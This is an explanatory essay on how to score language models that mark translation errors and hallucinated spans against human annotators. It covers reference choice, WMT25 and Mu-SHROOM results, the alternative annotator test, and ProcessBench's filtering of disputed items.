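In the omission model, two annotators who each find half the errors have an F1 of 0.5 against each other. A model that finds every error has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 against either annotator, so its F1 is 0.67. This is the highest expected F1 any model can have against a single annotator.

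In the contest for finding hallucinated spans, one team's best program matched the organizers' English labels more closely than the team's own members did. The organizers had combined several people's marks, which removes some individual mistakes, so a program can match the combined labels more closely than a typical person does.

A model can also beat the baseline by copying habits that annotators share, such as missing subtle errors. The annotators in the earlier example find 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, in texts with equal numbers of each.

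| Compared with one annotator | F1 |
|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.82 |
| A model that marks only the obvious errors | 0.90 |
| A model that marks every error | 0.67 |

The model that misses half of the errors gets the highest score, and the one that misses none gets the lowest.

### Which marks should be the reference?

In the running example, A marked positions 10–30 and 60–70, and B marked 15–30 and 80–90. Suppose a third annotator, C, marked only 10–25. A cautious model marks 10–30, and a thorough one marks 10–30, 60–70 and 80–90. The table gives each model's character F1, ignoring severity.

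| Reference | Cautious model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Average over A, B and C | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Union (text that anyone marked) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Majority (text that at least two marked) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Closest annotator | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The average F1 between two annotators is 0.57, so on average both models beat the human baseline. Which model is better depends on the reference. As with training labels, the union suits data where annotators miss many errors, and the majority suits data where they make many random false marks.

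When a model is scored against the closest annotator, it gets full credit for matching any one annotator. That is reasonable if several answers are defensible, but adding annotators can raise the score and cannot lower it. Researchers should calculate the human baseline the same way. In the example, the baseline rises from 0.57 to 0.63 when each person's marks are compared only with the closest of the other two.

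Jarolím and colleagues had only two annotators per text, so they couldn't compute such a baseline when they scored models against the closer annotator. They also compared models with each annotator separately. Against the annotations made in Label Studio, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 32B reached F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.55, higher than the two annotators' 0.48 with each other. But these averages leave out texts for which a model returned evidence that wasn't in the source. If a model failed in this way on a fifth of the texts and each failure counted as 0, an F1 of 0.56 would fall to 0.45.

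With a single annotator, there is no human baseline for a model's score. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* had one professional per language mark 225 translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached a character F1 of 0.48 and the next-best system 0.28, which supports ranking the systems. However, it is unknown whether a second professional would have scored 0.4 or 0.7.

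### Scoring against the share of annotators

A benchmark can also keep the votes instead of reducing them to one set of marks. In the example, all three people marked positions 15–25, two marked 10–15 and 25–30, and one each marked 60–70 and 80–90. Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 contest on hallucinated spans, required programs to give the probability that each character was hallucinated. One score was the rank correlation between these probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The other was the IoU between the program's spans and a single set of spans made from the votes.

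If the two models in the example give 1 to every character they mark and 0 to the rest, the rank correlation is 0.79 for the cautious model and 0.96 for the thorough one. A program that ranked the characters in the same order as the votes would get 1. Only the order counts, so probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would score the same as 1, 0.67 and 0.33. When nobody marks anything, the correlation is undefined, and the scorer needs a special rule.

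*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 0.53 for IoU and 0.57 for the correlation. Other teams imitated the annotation process. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) had one model propose spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) gave several models different roles to simulate a crowd.

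Predicting the share of annotators who mark an error is a fair goal when they disagree because the case is ambiguous, but not when some of them overlooked the error. If two of three annotators miss an invented date, the model scores best by predicting 0.33 for that date, although the date is certainly false.

### How close do models come to people?

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) scored automatic systems and a second group of human annotators against the same human marks, using pooled character F1 with half credit when the severity was wrong.

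| Translation | Second human group | Best automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 93.4% | 35.4% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.0% | 20.6% |
| English–Icelandic | 38.2% | 28.7% |
| Czech–German | 35.0% | 15.1% |
| English–Japanese | 12.0% | 10.1% |

Averaged over all 16 language pairs, the main systems scored between 9% and 13%, and the published human average is 47.48%. The human figure is too high, because only 14 pairs had a second set of human marks, and those pairs average 40.0%. Counting the two missing pairs as 100% gives exactly 47.48%. On the same 14 pairs, the best system, GemSpanEval, averages 13.0%, still about a third of the human average.

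The human baseline varies for reasons unrelated to skill. Annotators often marked whole segments of the Maasai translations as wrong, and two annotators who do this agree almost perfectly. For Japanese, the best system nearly matches the second human group only because the two groups hardly agree with each other.

Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B in 2026. The table gives the F1 between human annotators, and also the highest F1 that any of the four models reached with human annotators.

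| | Between people | Best model with people |
|---|---|---|
| WMT23: any overlap | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| WMT23: major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| WMT23: minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| WMT23: mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| WMT23: grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| WMT23: error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| WMT25: any overlap | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| WMT25: character overlap | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Models match human annotators on mistranslations, the most frequent category, and on two labels where the annotators agree very little with each other. They do much worse than the annotators on minor errors. Some of the WMT23 results may be too high because the models could have seen those annotations in training.

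The results for overall scores are similar. On the WMT25 data, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than they agreed with each other in 8 of the 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and significantly worse in 20. Among the 70 other language pairs, three of the four models beat the human baseline on those that didn't involve English, where human agreement was lowest.

When annotators agree only weakly, a model can agree with them more than they agree with each other and still be far from perfect. If each annotator's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and two annotators' scores correlate at 0.25, then a perfect model would correlate at √0.25 = 0.5 with each annotator. A model at 0.3 would already exceed the human figure.

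Comparing models with people can also reveal problems in the human labels. Almaghout and colleagues suspect a faulty round of human annotation for English to Hindi and English to Thai, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed far more with one round than with the other. For Egyptian Arabic, the models' scores were wrong. Models and people were both told to give 0 to translations in the wrong variety, but the models rated these translations highly, so alpha between models and people was negative.

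Locating a model's marks in the text can also introduce errors. At least 80% of the positions the models gave didn't match the text they quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues searched for the quoted text and used its first occurrence. If the text occurs more than once, this method can put a correct mark in the wrong place. GemSpanEval avoids the problem because its developers trained it to quote extra words until the passage is unique.

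### When a correct mark has no human match

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with human annotators on three tasks. On reports written from data, three of the models mostly reached or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers. The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.33 with the crowdworkers when categories had to match. On propaganda, γ between experts was 0.31. The paper's text gives 0.16 as the best γ for a model, but its detailed results list 0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On translations, the best model's F1 was 0.26, and too few texts had two annotators to compute a human baseline.

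Agreement with human marks underestimated the quality of the models' marks. Kasner and colleagues judged a sample of marks from the data reports without knowing which model had made them. They found 52 of 108 correct (48%), about the same as the 45% for crowdworkers. Yet the models' correct marks had only a 51% character overlap with human marks, or 24% if the category had to match, so much of the text that the models correctly marked would count as a false alarm. The reviewers picked equal numbers of marks from each category, so these percentages don't describe a model's typical output. Reviewing marks also can't reveal errors that neither people nor models marked.

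WMT will score error-free texts separately in 2026, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for a system that guesses. The labels still come from human annotators, so a system that finds an error they missed will lose points.

### Could a model replace one of the annotators?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a leave-one-out test for deciding whether a model can stand in for a person. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

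1. Set one annotator aside, and measure how well she and the model each match the remaining annotators on every item.
2. Calculate the model's advantage, which is the share of items where it matches the others at least as well as she does. Her advantage is the reverse share, and ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's advantage is significantly greater than hers minus ε, a margin that researchers set to reflect the higher cost of human work.
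4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In the three-annotator example, with A set aside, the cautious model's average F1 with B and C is 0.76 and A's is 0.61, so the model wins on that answer. Suppose that, over 100 answers, the model matches the others better on 35, A does so on 35, and they tie on 30. Ties count for both sides, so the model and A each have an advantage of 65%. The model wins against A with ε = 0.2 (p = 0.01) but not with ε = 0.

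The margin therefore lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. Using a model can save a lot of money. Kasner and colleagues estimate that marking 1,000 reports would cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. To rank models, they recommend averaging each model's advantage across all annotators, because counting wins is too coarse.

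Low human agreement weakens the test because the remaining annotators' labels are the reference. Suppose three people label 100 steps correct or incorrect by tossing coins. A model that also tosses coins will agree with any two of them about as often as the third person does, and with ε = 0.2 it passes almost every time. The result is accurate, since the model is as good as these people, but its labels are random and shouldn't be used.

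When errors are rare, a useless model can pass the test even if the annotators are reliable. If 5% of steps are wrong and each annotator finds 90% of them, a model that labels every step "correct" loses to a person on fewer than 4% of steps. That is well within a margin of 0.1, so the model would usually pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for such unbalanced labels, and anyone testing step labels should use it.

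Almaghout and colleagues used a variant of the leave-one-out approach for overall scores, replacing each round of human annotation in turn with the model's and calculating alpha over the whole test set. They warn against treating a model's higher agreement as proof that it can replace people, because the human labels are so unreliable.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the need for the same people to label every item. It repeatedly samples items and several human labels for each, replaces one human label with the model's, and tests whether agreement in the mixed group is no worse than in the all-human group. On real data, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task. Low agreement probably weakens this test too, because one bad annotator can hardly lower agreement that is already near zero.

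### What is lost when a benchmark drops disputed items?

Some benchmarks avoid the choice of reference by keeping only items on which annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the ProcessBench solutions this way. If a process reward model is right on 80% of the retained solutions, its accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, assuming the rest could be labeled correctly.

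The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, since experts tend to disagree on hard solutions and models do worse on hard problems. In the original tests, the reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored an F1 of 68.2 on school arithmetic and 44.3 on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection. They acknowledge that discarding solutions may bias the mix of problems, but suggest that the discarded ones may have been beyond the annotators' abilities, in which case nobody could have scored a model on them fairly. The benchmark still doesn't measure what rewards a model would give to such solutions, which it will have to score in training.

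Filtering also raises the human baseline. Every retained label has three votes, so the share of experts who matched it is 100% when three judged the solution, 75% when four did and 60% when five did. On Omni-MATH, this share averages 83% for flawed solutions and 94% for correct ones, which gives an F1 of 88. The best model in the original tests, o1-mini, scored 82. The experts' figure is too high for a fair comparison, because each expert's vote helped decide the label and the solutions that divided them most were removed.

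Zheng and colleagues also dropped a smaller group, under 1% of solutions, in which the final answer was wrong but the experts had agreed that every step was correct. Most were for olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference answer was wrong, the experts had all missed an error in these solutions, so removing them improves the labels. But they could all have missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer too, where no mismatch would reveal them.

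A benchmark could keep the disputed solutions and publish the votes. If five experts split 2–2–1 over which step is wrong, a model that names one of the steps with two votes agrees with 40% of the experts, while an expert agrees on average with 20% of the other four. Reporting these solutions separately would show whether a reward model at least penalizes a step that some expert objected to, without treating any one answer as correct.
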